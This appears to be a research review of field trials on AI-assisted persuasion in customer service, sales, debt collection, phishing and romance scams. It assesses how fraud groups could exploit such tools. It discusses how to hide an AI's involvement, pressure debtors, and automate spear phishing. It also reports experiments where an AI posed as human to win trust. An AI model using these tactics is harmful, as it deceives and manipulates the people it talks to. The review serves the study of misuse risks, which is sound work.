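Zhang and Narayandas (2025) ran a year-long experiment with 138 customer service workers and more than 250,000 chats. The company gave workers access to AI suggestions on many different dates, and the researchers check in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* that the order was effectively random. Workers with suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the study from Harvard Business School's AI Institute. Their messages also scored higher for empathy, information and problem-solving, with the biggest increase in empathy. The tool's effect was equivalent to nearly five months of experience. The researchers estimate that it would cut response times by 70% for a hypothetical worker on their first day.

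Some of these customers wanted to cancel a subscription. Their conversations are the closest any of the service trials comes to persuasion, because the worker has a reason to change the customer's mind. The AI helped workers find out why customers wanted to leave and suggest an alternative, and the customers' mood improved noticeably, though a customer in a better mood may still cancel. When customers complained repeatedly about the same failure, such as late deliveries, faster and kinder replies barely improved their mood.

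Fast replies sometimes backfired. When a chatbot had failed to help customers and the human who took over replied very quickly, the customers suspected that they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies helped restore their trust. A coached persuader who wants to benefit from being human may therefore have to wait before sending the AI's text, losing some of the speed that seemed to help the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

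AI can also let a persuader work in a language they don't speak. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an international shopping platform added live translation to its customer service chats. About 200,000 customers who did not speak English contacted the platform in October 2023, and workers in the Philippines answered them. Two-thirds of the customers chatted with a worker who had AI translation in both directions, and the rest with a worker who had none. Translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%, according to the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

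Here the human still decides what to say and the AI changes only the language, so the trial provides little evidence about how persuasive AI's ideas are. It matters for manipulation because translation extends reach. The platform had been using English-speaking workers because native speakers for each market cost about three times as much. A fraud group faces the same difference in wages, and translation would let its existing staff target people in countries where it could not afford to hire.

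### When AI opens the call and a human closes it

Sales trials measure an outcome closer to persuasion, which is whether the customer buys. In *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 2023), Jia, Luo and colleagues studied a company that sells credit cards by phone. Instead of giving sellers live suggestions, an AI voice system handled the first part of the call, following a script to find out whether the customer was interested. It then passed interested customers to a human, who answered their questions and tried to close the sale. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to this arrangement or to an all-human team. The 40 sellers were divided into a more skilled and a less skilled group.

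The Translational Research Center (2025) at Temple University, where Luo works, reports in a summary of the same title that sellers with AI assistance answered 2.33 times as many questions outside the AI's training, and that credit-card sales conversions nearly doubled. The more skilled sellers gained the most.

The conversion rate could have doubled without the sellers becoming twice as persuasive. The summary does not specify whether the rate is per customer called or per interested customer. If it is per customer called, the whole arrangement sold almost twice as much from the same list of names. If it is per interested customer, some of the increase could have arisen because the AI passed on only the customers most likely to buy. The researchers attribute the extra sales to the sellers' better answers, but they did not randomise how well sellers answered, so customers readier to buy may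 also have asked questions that were easier to answer well. With only 40 sellers, a few very good ones could also account for much of the difference between the skill groups.

*From Mundane to Creative* reports interviews in which the sellers described how the job had changed. Before the AI screened their calls, they spent most of their time trying to get through, being hung up on and having very short conversations. Afterwards, nearly every call was a real conversation. The more skilled sellers liked this and used the time to work out new ways to answer difficult questions. The less skilled found the serious customers harder to persuade, and felt nervous and demoralised.

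Fang and colleagues found that, in text chats, online shoppers who dealt with an AI first and could reach a human when needed spent 11.5% more than those who dealt only with humans, though the difference was only weakly significant.

Both arrangements combine automation with the human contact of coaching. The AI talks to the target only while the conversation is routine, and then a person takes over. A fraud group could divide the work the same way, using AI to find people willing to talk and assigning its best liars to them.

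### AI coaches for sales staff

Practice coaching helped yet another group most. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, *Journal of Marketing*, 2021) reports three randomised experiments at two financial technology companies. The AI coach analysed each seller's recorded conversations with customers and suggested improvements.

In the first experiment, 429 sellers received training from either the AI coach or a human manager. Middle-ranked sellers gained the most from having the AI instead of the manager, while the bottom and top sellers gained little. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), the researchers' summary, explains that the weakest sellers could not absorb the amount of feedback the AI produced, and the strongest disliked taking advice from a machine.

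The other two experiments tested remedies. In one, with 100 bottom-ranked sellers, the researchers reduced the amount of AI feedback, and performance improved substantially. In the other, with 451 bottom- and top-ranked sellers, human managers passed on the AI's feedback in their own words, which combined the AI's ability to find mistakes with the managers' skill in explaining them. Both groups then did better than sellers who had only the AI or only the manager, and the bottom group gained more.

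These experiments compare an AI coach with a human one, so they don't show how much sellers gain from having a coach at all. They suggest that a criminal boss could make an AI coach more effective by having a person deliver its advice.

### Why novices and experts benefit from different kinds of help

In the draft of their study, as reported by the personnel management news site HR Dive, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond argued that live suggestions mainly help novices because the suggestions contain what experts already know. They reasoned that the AI had captured the unwritten knowledge of the company's best workers, so a novice who followed its advice would be copying them, while the best workers would mostly be advised to do what they already did.

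Dividing the work between an AI and a seller helps experts more than novices, because it gives each person more of the conversations in which skill matters. Suppose two sellers each talk to ten interested customers a day, and the novice sells to one of them and the expert to three. Live suggestions might raise the novice to two sales and leave the expert at three. If an AI instead screens the calls so that each seller talks to 20 interested customers, the novice again goes from one sale to two, but the expert goes from three to six. The expert gains three times as much, and the gap is wider still if we count novices who are overwhelmed by talking only to serious customers.

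Workers have to understand and accept the feedback from practice coaching before it can help them. The middle group may have gained most because they knew enough to make sense of detailed feedback but didn't yet feel like experts, which may have made them more willing to listen to it. Live suggestions avoid much of this problem because a novice can send a good reply without understanding why it is good.

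This pattern may not hold for all kinds of persuasion. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on AI at work and found that novices tend to gain more than experts on simple tasks, but that results were mixed on complex tasks, which demand more knowledge and context or have less clear goals. A refund chat with fixed rules is fairly simple, but winning over a suspicious investor who asks unexpected questions takes more judgement, and a novice may not notice when the AI's suggestion is bad.

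The review also warns that novices may gain on simple tasks because they submit the AI's work unchanged. A persuader who does this is little more than a human front for an autonomous persuader. Unlike the support workers who learned from the AI's suggestions, such a persuader would be unable to continue once the AI was unavailable.

### Trials that measure sales

A sales trial may provide the missing randomised test of real-time coaching. It was still in progress when Bloom and Moore (2026) registered their analysis, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, in May 2026. A large technology company gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and show suggestions in real time, while others worked without them. The trial covers thousands of employees over several quarters of 2024 and 2025. Its outcomes include how often staff pitched a product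 and how often they won the sale. The company also assigned each customer to one group or the other, so that no customer dealt with both assisted and unassisted staff.

This design could finally show whether coached sellers succeed more often, but not how much of any improvement comes from live suggestions, because the staff received several tools together. The company gave the tools to everyone after the trial, so it was presumably satisfied with them, although time savings alone could have been reason enough.

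Wu and Xu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance*, registered a smaller trial at a Chinese education company, where about 500 course counsellors try to persuade parents to enrol their children in the next set of lessons. All can use an AI database, but only a third get demonstrations and regular reminders to use it with parents. The outcome is whether the parents keep paying, so the trial does test persuasion. But it measures the effect of encouragement on counsellors who already have access, so a small effect could mean either that the AI doesn't help or that the counsellors ignored the reminders.

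Vendors advertise gains such as sellers reaching their targets 32% faster, the headline figure in Darwin AI's *AI Sales Copilots in 2026*. Without a published control group, readers can't tell how much of such a gain is due to the software.

An AI coach can also raise sales by telling the seller when to give up. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) presents an AI system that follows a sales call and advises the seller to end it when a sale is too unlikely to be worth the time. Sellers judge this badly: they stay too long on calls that fail, and near the end of a shift they cut calls short whether or not they are promising. Applied to real sales conversations, the system's advice would reduce the time spent on failed calls by 54% and keep nearly all of the sales. If sellers used the saved time for new calls, expected sales would rise by up to 37%.

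That increase assumes that failed calls take up half of a seller's working time. Cutting that half by 54% frees 27% of the day, and 1/0.73 is about 1.37. The figure is a projection and also assumes that there are always more customers to call. None of the increase comes from better persuasion, and the success rate per call may fall slightly because the seller abandons a few calls that would have ended in a sale. For a fraudster with a long list of phone numbers, the effect would still be much the same as becoming more persuasive, because less time would go to people who were never going to pay and more to finding those who would.

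## Field trials of AI that sells and collects debts by itself

In the trials of assistance, a human handled at least part of each conversation, but other companies have left the whole conversation to an AI and compared its results with those of their staff. AI matched human sellers in online chat. At collecting debts, it did much worse than humans in one study and much better in another. The two debt studies used different AI systems, and their borrowers knew different things about who was calling.

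### A sales agent on 100 websites

The largest trial, Tannenbaum's study of the sales agent Javo, ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites selling things such as furniture, hair care and hotel rooms. Most of the 14.8 million visitors had an equal chance of seeing Javo or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the same interface, product data and filters. A smaller group saw no agent. Javo runs on a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, which the company trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

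Offering visitors Javo, a purpose-built AI sales agent, raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with offering no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9%). Among visitors who chatted, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. In 82% of conversations, Javo asked what the customer needed before recommending anything, compared with 81% for human staff and 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent. A trial that uses a general-purpose model may therefore understate what a purpose-built AI seller can do.

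Twenty of the sites already had staff answering chats, and there some visitors got the usual human chat instead of Javo. The 59 staff had a median of 25 months in the job and kept their normal scripts, incentives and hours. Their conversion rate was 11.20%, though the best sellers a company could hire might do better. Javo's rate was 11.26%, which is not a statistically significant difference, with a confidence interval from 5% worse to 6% better. Customers rated the two almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

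Visitors knew whether they were getting an AI or a human before they typed anything, because Javo's greeting identified it as an AI and the human chat window showed a first name. The two groups of chatters may therefore have differed from the start. The comparison understates Javo's skill if Javo attracted more casual browsers, and overstates it if Javo put off people with difficult questions. Tannenbaum planned to check this by comparing everyone who was offered each kind of chat and by calculating how large the bias could be, but reports neither result. The paper also changes its threshold for calling Javo no worse than humans from a shortfall of 10% in the design to 7% in the results. It should have kept the same threshold, though Javo passes both.

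Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites came from his network of clients. No independent statistician reviewed the analysis. Someone without a stake in the product should repeat the trial before anyone treats the match with human staff as settled.

### What a conversation costs

A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a human. The human figure is the full hourly cost of employing the staff divided by the number of conversations they handled per hour. For example, a worker who costs $34 an hour would cost $3.40 per conversation when handling ten an hour, and $6.80 in a quiet hour with five. The AI figure covers computing and monitoring but leaves out the cost of building Javo and any profit the company adds to the price, so a website owner would save less than the $3.34 difference.

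Dividing cost by conversion rate gives about 53 cents per conversion for the AI and $30 for the human. The AI would still be much cheaper if its true cost were ten times higher. But a company that earns $1,000 from each sale can afford $30 to make one, and would gain more from a seller who closes more often than from a cheaper one.

The trial also provides some evidence that an AI doesn't have to manipulate people to sell as well as humans. Both AI agents had instructions and filters against false urgency, invented reviews and similar tactics. Javo matched the staff, and human auditors found such tactics in only 0.01% of its messages.

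It is unclear whether a less restrained version would sell more. In a separate test with artificial customers, Tannenbaum removed the training examples that teach Javo to respect store policy and stick to facts in the catalogue. Javo's sales score rose from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, this version only lacked those examples and had not been trained to manipulate.

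### Comparing AI with nothing and with people

Javo's 10% gain over no agent shows that having someone answer questions helps, but not whether a human would have done better. The same problem affects the largest gain Fang and colleagues found on the international shopping platform that also tested live translation. In September and October 2023, 44,614 customers there asked a question before buying. About two-thirds got answers from an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying no customer service was available.

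The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and the share of customers who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%. Any competent answer might have had this effect. Some customers in the other group may also have left because the message annoyed them, which would inflate the chatbot's measured effect.

Fang and colleagues dealt with this by running further comparisons that included human staff. Their estimates imply the following spending per customer:

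| Who answered | Average spending | Compared with no service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 | – |
| Human staff | $1.89 | +12% |
| AI chatbot | $1.96 | +16% |
| AI chatbot, with a human taking over when needed | $2.11 | +25% |

Human staff would thus have produced about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain. Spending was 3.7% higher with the AI than with human staff, but the data are compatible with anything from about 6% lower to 14% higher. The chatbot ran less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and already sold about as much as people did.

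The last row of the table is a rare case where the synergy ratio S can be calculated from real sales. It is 2.11/1.96, or about 1.08, though Fang and colleagues did not test whether the combination's lead over the AI alone could be due to chance. The humans took over conversations instead of delivering the AI's words, so the ratio reflects a division of labour rather than coaching.

In another trial on the same platform, AI replaced people in writing persuasive letters. When a customer asks for a card payment to be reversed (a chargeback), the seller can contest the request with evidence and a written defence. Sellers did not respond to more than half of these disputes. Between October and December 2023, either three to five outsourced workers or an AI agent took over these unanswered disputes in a trial with about 30,000 customers. The AI raised the success rate by 15%, according to the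 platform's analysts, who did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

The workers had little chance to do well. If half of the roughly 15,000 disputes in their group reached them, each of the five workers would have had about 1,500 cases in two months, or more than 30 per working day. They handled a small fraction carefully and answered most of the others with templates. The AI could write a separate defence for every case, so the trial shows the value of handling many cases but does not show whether the AI would beat a worker who had an hour for each letter.

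### AI callers who collected less

Collecting debts is harder than selling to online shoppers, who are often already thinking of buying something, because debtors must part with money and get nothing new in return. It is also harder than the task in an earlier charity experiment, where AI raised more than professional canvassers did but donors were giving away a £1 bonus. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a Chinese online lender whose staff and AI system phoned borrowers who had missed a payment. The data cover more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022, averaging about $160.

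Each month the lender randomly selected a test group of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Half got calls from the AI on days two to five after the due date and from humans after that. The other half got calls only from humans. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, giving slightly less weight to later payments.

| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI group | Shortfall compared with the human-only group |
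|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 pp |
| 5 | AI | 12 pp |
| 10 | Humans | 2 pp |
| 30 | Humans | 0.8 pp |
| 360 | Humans | 0.7 pp |

On the first day of calls, the AI collected a third less than humans. Human callers then took over and recovered most of the difference within days, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called had still repaid less, by about 1% of the initial late payment. These borrowers were also more likely to miss future payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next one and 1.3 points for the twelfth.

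Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start affects a borrower's behaviour a year later, since four days of AI calls seem too little to do so. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend repaid 1.5 percentage points less that day, and those first called by an inexperienced human repaid 1.1 points less. Both gaps soon closed. But even these callers did far better than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

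The AI normally kept a case for good if the debtor had no more than 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which went to humans by the sixth day. The AI was 9 percentage points behind after a month and still 5 points behind after a year.

### Why borrowers paid humans sooner

In the first call that each borrower answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human. But the AI's conversations lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for humans, and 21 percentage points fewer borrowers promised to pay. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who made one to a human.

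Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The comparison can't prove this, because borrowers chose whether to promise, and a more skilful caller may have persuaded different borrowers to promise.

A survey experiment offers some support. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, had 3,514 people in Europe read the script of a debt call with either a human or an AI assistant. They estimate that 19% of readers felt stigmatised by the human and 11% by the AI. Readers were slightly less willing to return a favour after reading the AI script (69%, compared with 72%). Two of the three researchers work for a debt collection company, and the participants did not have to pay anything.

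Some of the human advantage came from pressure. The lender's callers could phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues, and by the fourth day humans were doing this much more often than the AI. In April 2022 the lender banned such calls before the fifth day. The AI's shortfall through day four was 13.3 percentage points before the change and 9.4 afterwards. If nothing else changed, these calls explain nearly a third of the earlier gap. They are closer to manipulation than anything in the sales trials. The AI could have made the same calls, so this part of the gap reflects how the lender used its callers more than how persuasive they were.

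Human callers were also cheap. From the wages that Choi and colleagues report, a 47-second call cost the lender about 13 US cents in fixed pay, compared with $3.40 for a human chat in the Javo trial. After they subtracted wages, the AI roughly matched humans on small debts. When they gave larger debts more weight, starting with the AI still left the lender 0.39 percentage points worse off after a year. The calculation omits the costs of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the AI. Still, it shows that automation saves much less where wages are low, as they are in many places where fraud groups hire.

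### What kind of AI made the calls

The lender's AI, introduced in 2018, followed a four-stage script and was not a language model. After telling the borrower about the debt, it sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and gave a standard response. If a reply fitted no category, for example because the borrower was shouting, the AI ended the call. Its synthetic voice was easy to recognise as a machine's.

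Today's voice systems can answer unscripted objections and sound far more human, so much of the gap that Choi and colleagues measured may have disappeared. During their study, upgrades to speech recognition in 2021 raised what the AI collected in its first five days by 3 percentage points, about a quarter of its shortfall. Humans then collected less when they took over, because the borrowers who were easier to persuade had already paid. Even with such improvements, borrowers might feel less bound by a promise to a machine, as long as they know that they are talking to one.

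Tests of newer systems have mostly measured other things. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a language model to make debt collection calls in Thai and tested whether it followed legal procedure, such as confirming the debtor's identity before mentioning the debt. The model can speak only sentences from an approved list, so even a modern AI caller may stay close to a script in a regulated industry. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, an agent trained to recover money while keeping the conversation pleasant, and uses another AI to judge how pleasant the conversation was.

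*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a field experiment with real job applicants, found that those interviewed by a modern voice AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Getting people to talk about themselves is useful to a manipulator, but it is a different skill from getting them to pay. No published field trial appears to have compared how much money modern voice AI and human callers collect.

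### AI callers who collected more

AI collected far more than human staff did in two randomised experiments at a loan collection firm, reported by Fang, Chang and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*. The firm specified which emotions to display to borrowers and did not tell the borrowers when an AI was calling. The AI displayed the required emotions, both positive and negative, more accurately than the human staff did.

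When the instructions suited the case, the AI outperformed humans by 49 to 94%. Suitable instructions called for a positive tone with borrowers who were only slightly late and a negative tone with those who kept paying late. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI did worse than humans because it followed them anyway. The human staff seem to have softened or ignored bad instructions and carried out good ones imperfectly. People coached by an AI would probably treat its suggestions the same way, which would protect against bad coaching but waste some of the value of good coaching.

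The AI's advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. Displaying anger or disapproval to make someone pay can become manipulative. It also strains people who have to do it all day, but an AI can keep it up on every call. Fang, Chang and colleagues recommend that managers use this ability to increase compliance, and an illegal lender could follow the same advice.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Chinese lender's unless the details of the calls matter a lot. Borrowers in Choi and colleagues' study could hear that they were talking to a machine, while the borrowers in these experiments were not told and may not have realised. That could explain much of the difference, since expressed disapproval probably has more force when it seems to come from a person. But the companies, scripts and emotional instructions also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate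 the effect of knowing that the caller is a machine.

### Does telling people that it is an AI still matter?

The best-known test of how disclosure affects sales is now old. In *Frontiers*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a loan-renewal sales call from a chatbot or a human. The calls were highly structured, which suited the chatbots of the time. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Early disclosure cut purchases by 79.7%.

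Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. The penalty for disclosure was smaller when it came later in the call and when the customer had used AI before. Hardly anyone had much experience of conversational AI in 2019, so the penalty has probably shrunk since then.

Later field evidence supports the same conclusion. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied calls in which a voice chatbot offered freight loads to 11,000 truck drivers in China. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections raised it by 5.6% and made conversations 25% longer, and these features still helped when the chatbot had identified itself. However, the chatbot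 was offering the drivers work, which is easier to accept from a machine than a request for money.

In text chat, telling people that they are talking to an AI may no longer make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a persuasive chatbot. A prominent notice that it was an AI made practically no difference, and opinions still moved by 13.1 points. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's instructions and its aim of persuading them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Participants seem to have been wary of the chatbot's purpose rather than of talking to a machine.

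Labels also did little in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In its two experiments, with 2,012 participants, leading models steered shoppers towards sponsored products. After the shopping task, the researchers explained that the study was about AI manipulation. Sales of those products then fell by 5 percentage points among shoppers who had seen an explicit label, about as much as among those who had seen none. If the label had already put shoppers on their guard, the explanation should have changed fewer of their minds.

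The Javo trial had no undisclosed version, but its results are hard to reconcile with a penalty as large as the one found in 2019. If disclosure had cut Javo's conversion rate by 79.7%, an undisclosed Javo would have converted 11.26/0.203, or about 55%, of the people who chatted with it, which is higher than any ordinary website's rate. But visitors who dislike AI may never have opened the chat, so Javo's conversion rate could leave out some of the penalty.

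The penalty may remain larger on the phone, where an AI interrupts people who did not ask to talk to it. In *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, a telemarketing experiment with 90,000 people, a one-way message got an 18% higher response rate than a conversational AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 disclosure test with a modern AI voice and a comparable sales offer.

### When the AI's words come from a human

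A disclosure penalty would favour coaching, because the target of a coached persuader is talking to a human. Suppose an undisclosed AI sells as well as a human, as it did in the experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues. If disclosure cut the AI's sales by 80%, a coached human would outsell it five to one, even if the coaching did not help. If disclosure cut them by 11%, the human would sell about 12% more. With no penalty, coaching would have to make the human more persuasive to have any advantage per conversation.

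The law may widen this difference for legitimate companies. Tannenbaum cites a Californian law and the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency rules have applied since August 2026, as reasons for having Javo identify itself. Such rules concern AI systems that interact with people, and they don't seem to cover an AI that only shows suggestions to a seller. A company could therefore avoid telling customers about the AI by having an employee read out the suggestions.

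Fraudsters ignore disclosure rules, so using a human caller helps them only if the target would otherwise notice the AI or demand proof that a person is there. Better synthetic voices make the AI harder to notice. Choi and colleagues point out that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is an AI and become less cooperative with all of them, including both honest and dishonest humans. A coached persuader on the phone would then lose much of the benefit of being human.

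## Evidence from phishing and romance scams

Phishing uses a deceptive message to make someone click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Fraud studies measure manipulation more directly than trials of sellers and debt collectors do, because a click on a phishing link, unlike a sale, means that a deception has worked. But the links in these studies lead to a harmless page, so the studies capture only the first step of a fraud.

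### A phishing experiment with and without human help

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people recruited around universities. The participants had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and did not know that the team would record their clicks.

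The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received a generic scam message, and another received an email written by human phishing experts. In the third group, an AI system looked up each person online, wrote a personal email and sent it without human help. In the fourth, two of the researchers could correct the AI's research and wording before the email went out. This is one of the few experiments with every group needed to calculate both U and S.

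| Source of the email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam message | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human review | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

U is 56/54, or about 1.04. S is the same, because the AI and the experts did equally well alone.

With groups this small, 1.04 is indistinguishable from 1. If one fewer person had clicked in the last group, its rate would have been 52% and U would have been 0.96. The 95% confidence interval for either ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.7, so the data fit both a large loss and a large gain from combining human and AI. To detect a true difference between 54% and 56% reliably, the researchers would have needed nearly 10,000 people in each group. They had planned for large differences and found them, such as the one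 between generic and personal emails.

The human baseline is also uncertain. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, discloses that a formatting error in 11 of the 24 expert emails turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, or 38%. The difference may be due to chance, but if 38% is the right baseline, U rises to about 1.5, while S stays at 1.04 because the AI alone becomes stronger than the human experts alone.

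The reviewers found little to correct. They changed the wording of 48% of the emails, usually by only one or a few words, and the background research for 8%. They never saw a need to make an email more persuasive.

Human help had mattered more a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 112 people. GPT-4 alone got 30 to 44% of them to click, humans following an established method got 69 to 79%, and the two together got 43 to 81%. The lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who never responded to the researchers. U was therefore between 0.6 and 1.03, so GPT-4 either hurt the humans' results or made little or no difference to them. But human guidance raised GPT-4's click rate by at least 40%.

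By 2024 the AI needed much less guidance. The researchers judged that 71% of its emails needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. But the human click rate fell from at least 69% to 54%, and the two experiments used different offers and recipients, so the click rates alone don't show that AI had caught up.

### What human review costs

Reviewing an AI email took 2 minutes and 41 seconds on average. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the whole job by hand for four test targets. That figure does not apply to the expert emails in the experiment, because the experts wrote one message and sent it to their entire group. The AI alone cost about four cents per email.

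Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a fraudster would earn per hour. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, that a payment averages $136, and that the fraudster could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. The fraudster would then make $98 an hour with AI alone, $40 with AI and human review, and $1 with human experts. The 2.35% rate comes from ordinary online marketing, so the dollar amounts are little more than guesses.

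The ranking of the two AI methods is more reliable because it depends mostly on time. The estimate is based on one minute of human attention for each unreviewed email. A reviewed email takes 2 minutes and 41 seconds, so it would have to succeed 2.7 times as often to earn as much per hour, which is impossible because the AI alone already succeeds 54% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that there is always another target. Heiding and colleagues make an exception for attacks on one particular person, such as the manager of a presidential campaign, where a few minutes of checking is trivial compared with what is at stake. Automation also has a fixed cost, which the researchers put at $16,120 for developing their system. At the middle conversion rate, a fraudster would need 9,878 targets to recover it.

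### A larger study in which the human did better

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The employees knew that test emails were coming but not exactly when. A senior security researcher wrote personalized emails to 100 employees chosen at random from those with information about them online, spending seven minutes on each email. An AI system wrote personalized emails to another 3,310.

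The human's emails had a click rate of 24%, compared with 10% for the AI's. Generic messages had a rate of about 4%, whether a human or an AI wrote them. The interval for the human's rate is wide, at 17 to 34%, but lies entirely above the AI's rate.

This contradicts the tie in the smaller experiment, probably for two reasons. First, Czybik and colleagues ran small open models on their own hardware because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid commercial services, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024. Second, the human in the larger study wrote a separate email for each target, while the experts in the smaller one did not. But one person wrote all 100 emails, so the 24% may reflect that researcher's talent more than the ability of humans in general.

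No group received AI emails that a human had reviewed, so U and S are unknown here. Human help might well have achieved more than in the smaller study, because the AI's emails left more to improve. For example, people with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's emails only about half as often as the others did, apparently because the AI wrote vaguer emails when it had more material, a problem that a reviewer could have noticed.

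Even this weaker AI would produce more victims per hour than the human. It needed about 45 seconds per email on one graphics processor, at a cost of under three cents. At that rate, it would write 80 emails and get about eight clicks an hour, while the human would write between eight and nine emails and get two clicks. With a list of only 100 people, though, the human would get 24 clicks and the AI ten.

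Neither study used a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so their results probably understate what an AI can now do alone. There may also be even less for a human reviewer to improve.

### How scam compounds divide the work

A phishing email needs to deceive someone for only a few seconds. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message and then talks the target into fake cryptocurrency investments. Crime groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do the work.

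For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, usually survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described a strict division of labour. Low-level workers find targets and win their trust, then must hand them over to senior staff, who extract the money. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar that the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. The paper's summary applies this figure to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from that one division.

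From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers routinely used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies to the target's latest message, which they then copied into the chat. This is the kind of real-time coaching that Alibaba's staff received. Before AI, the scam workers had copied from fixed scripts. An AI specialist at one crime group told the researchers, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

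Some groups were also testing more automated methods. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described such trials, in which AI wrote opening messages or helped one worker keep several conversations going at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of no group that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI, let alone an entire scam. The insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than AI. The groups also kept their most skilled people for the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

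Criminals thus seem to have arrived at an arrangement like that of the credit-card company, whose AI screened customers before its salespeople closed the deal. In the compounds, though, a human still pastes the AI's words into the early conversations.

### A week of messages from a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust without a worker in between. For seven days, participants texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both were human, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers adapted from scam playbooks and limited to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

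Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. About ten of them (46%; 95% confidence interval 27 to 65%) did what the AI asked, and about four (18%; 95% confidence interval 7 to 39%) did what the human asked.

Because everyone dealt with both partners, the gap in compliance is statistically significant at the 5% level only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The evidence on trust is firmer. Participants gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

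The AI and the human also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game respectively, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, whereas scam workers practise for months under threat of punishment. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers might do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than handing over one's savings.

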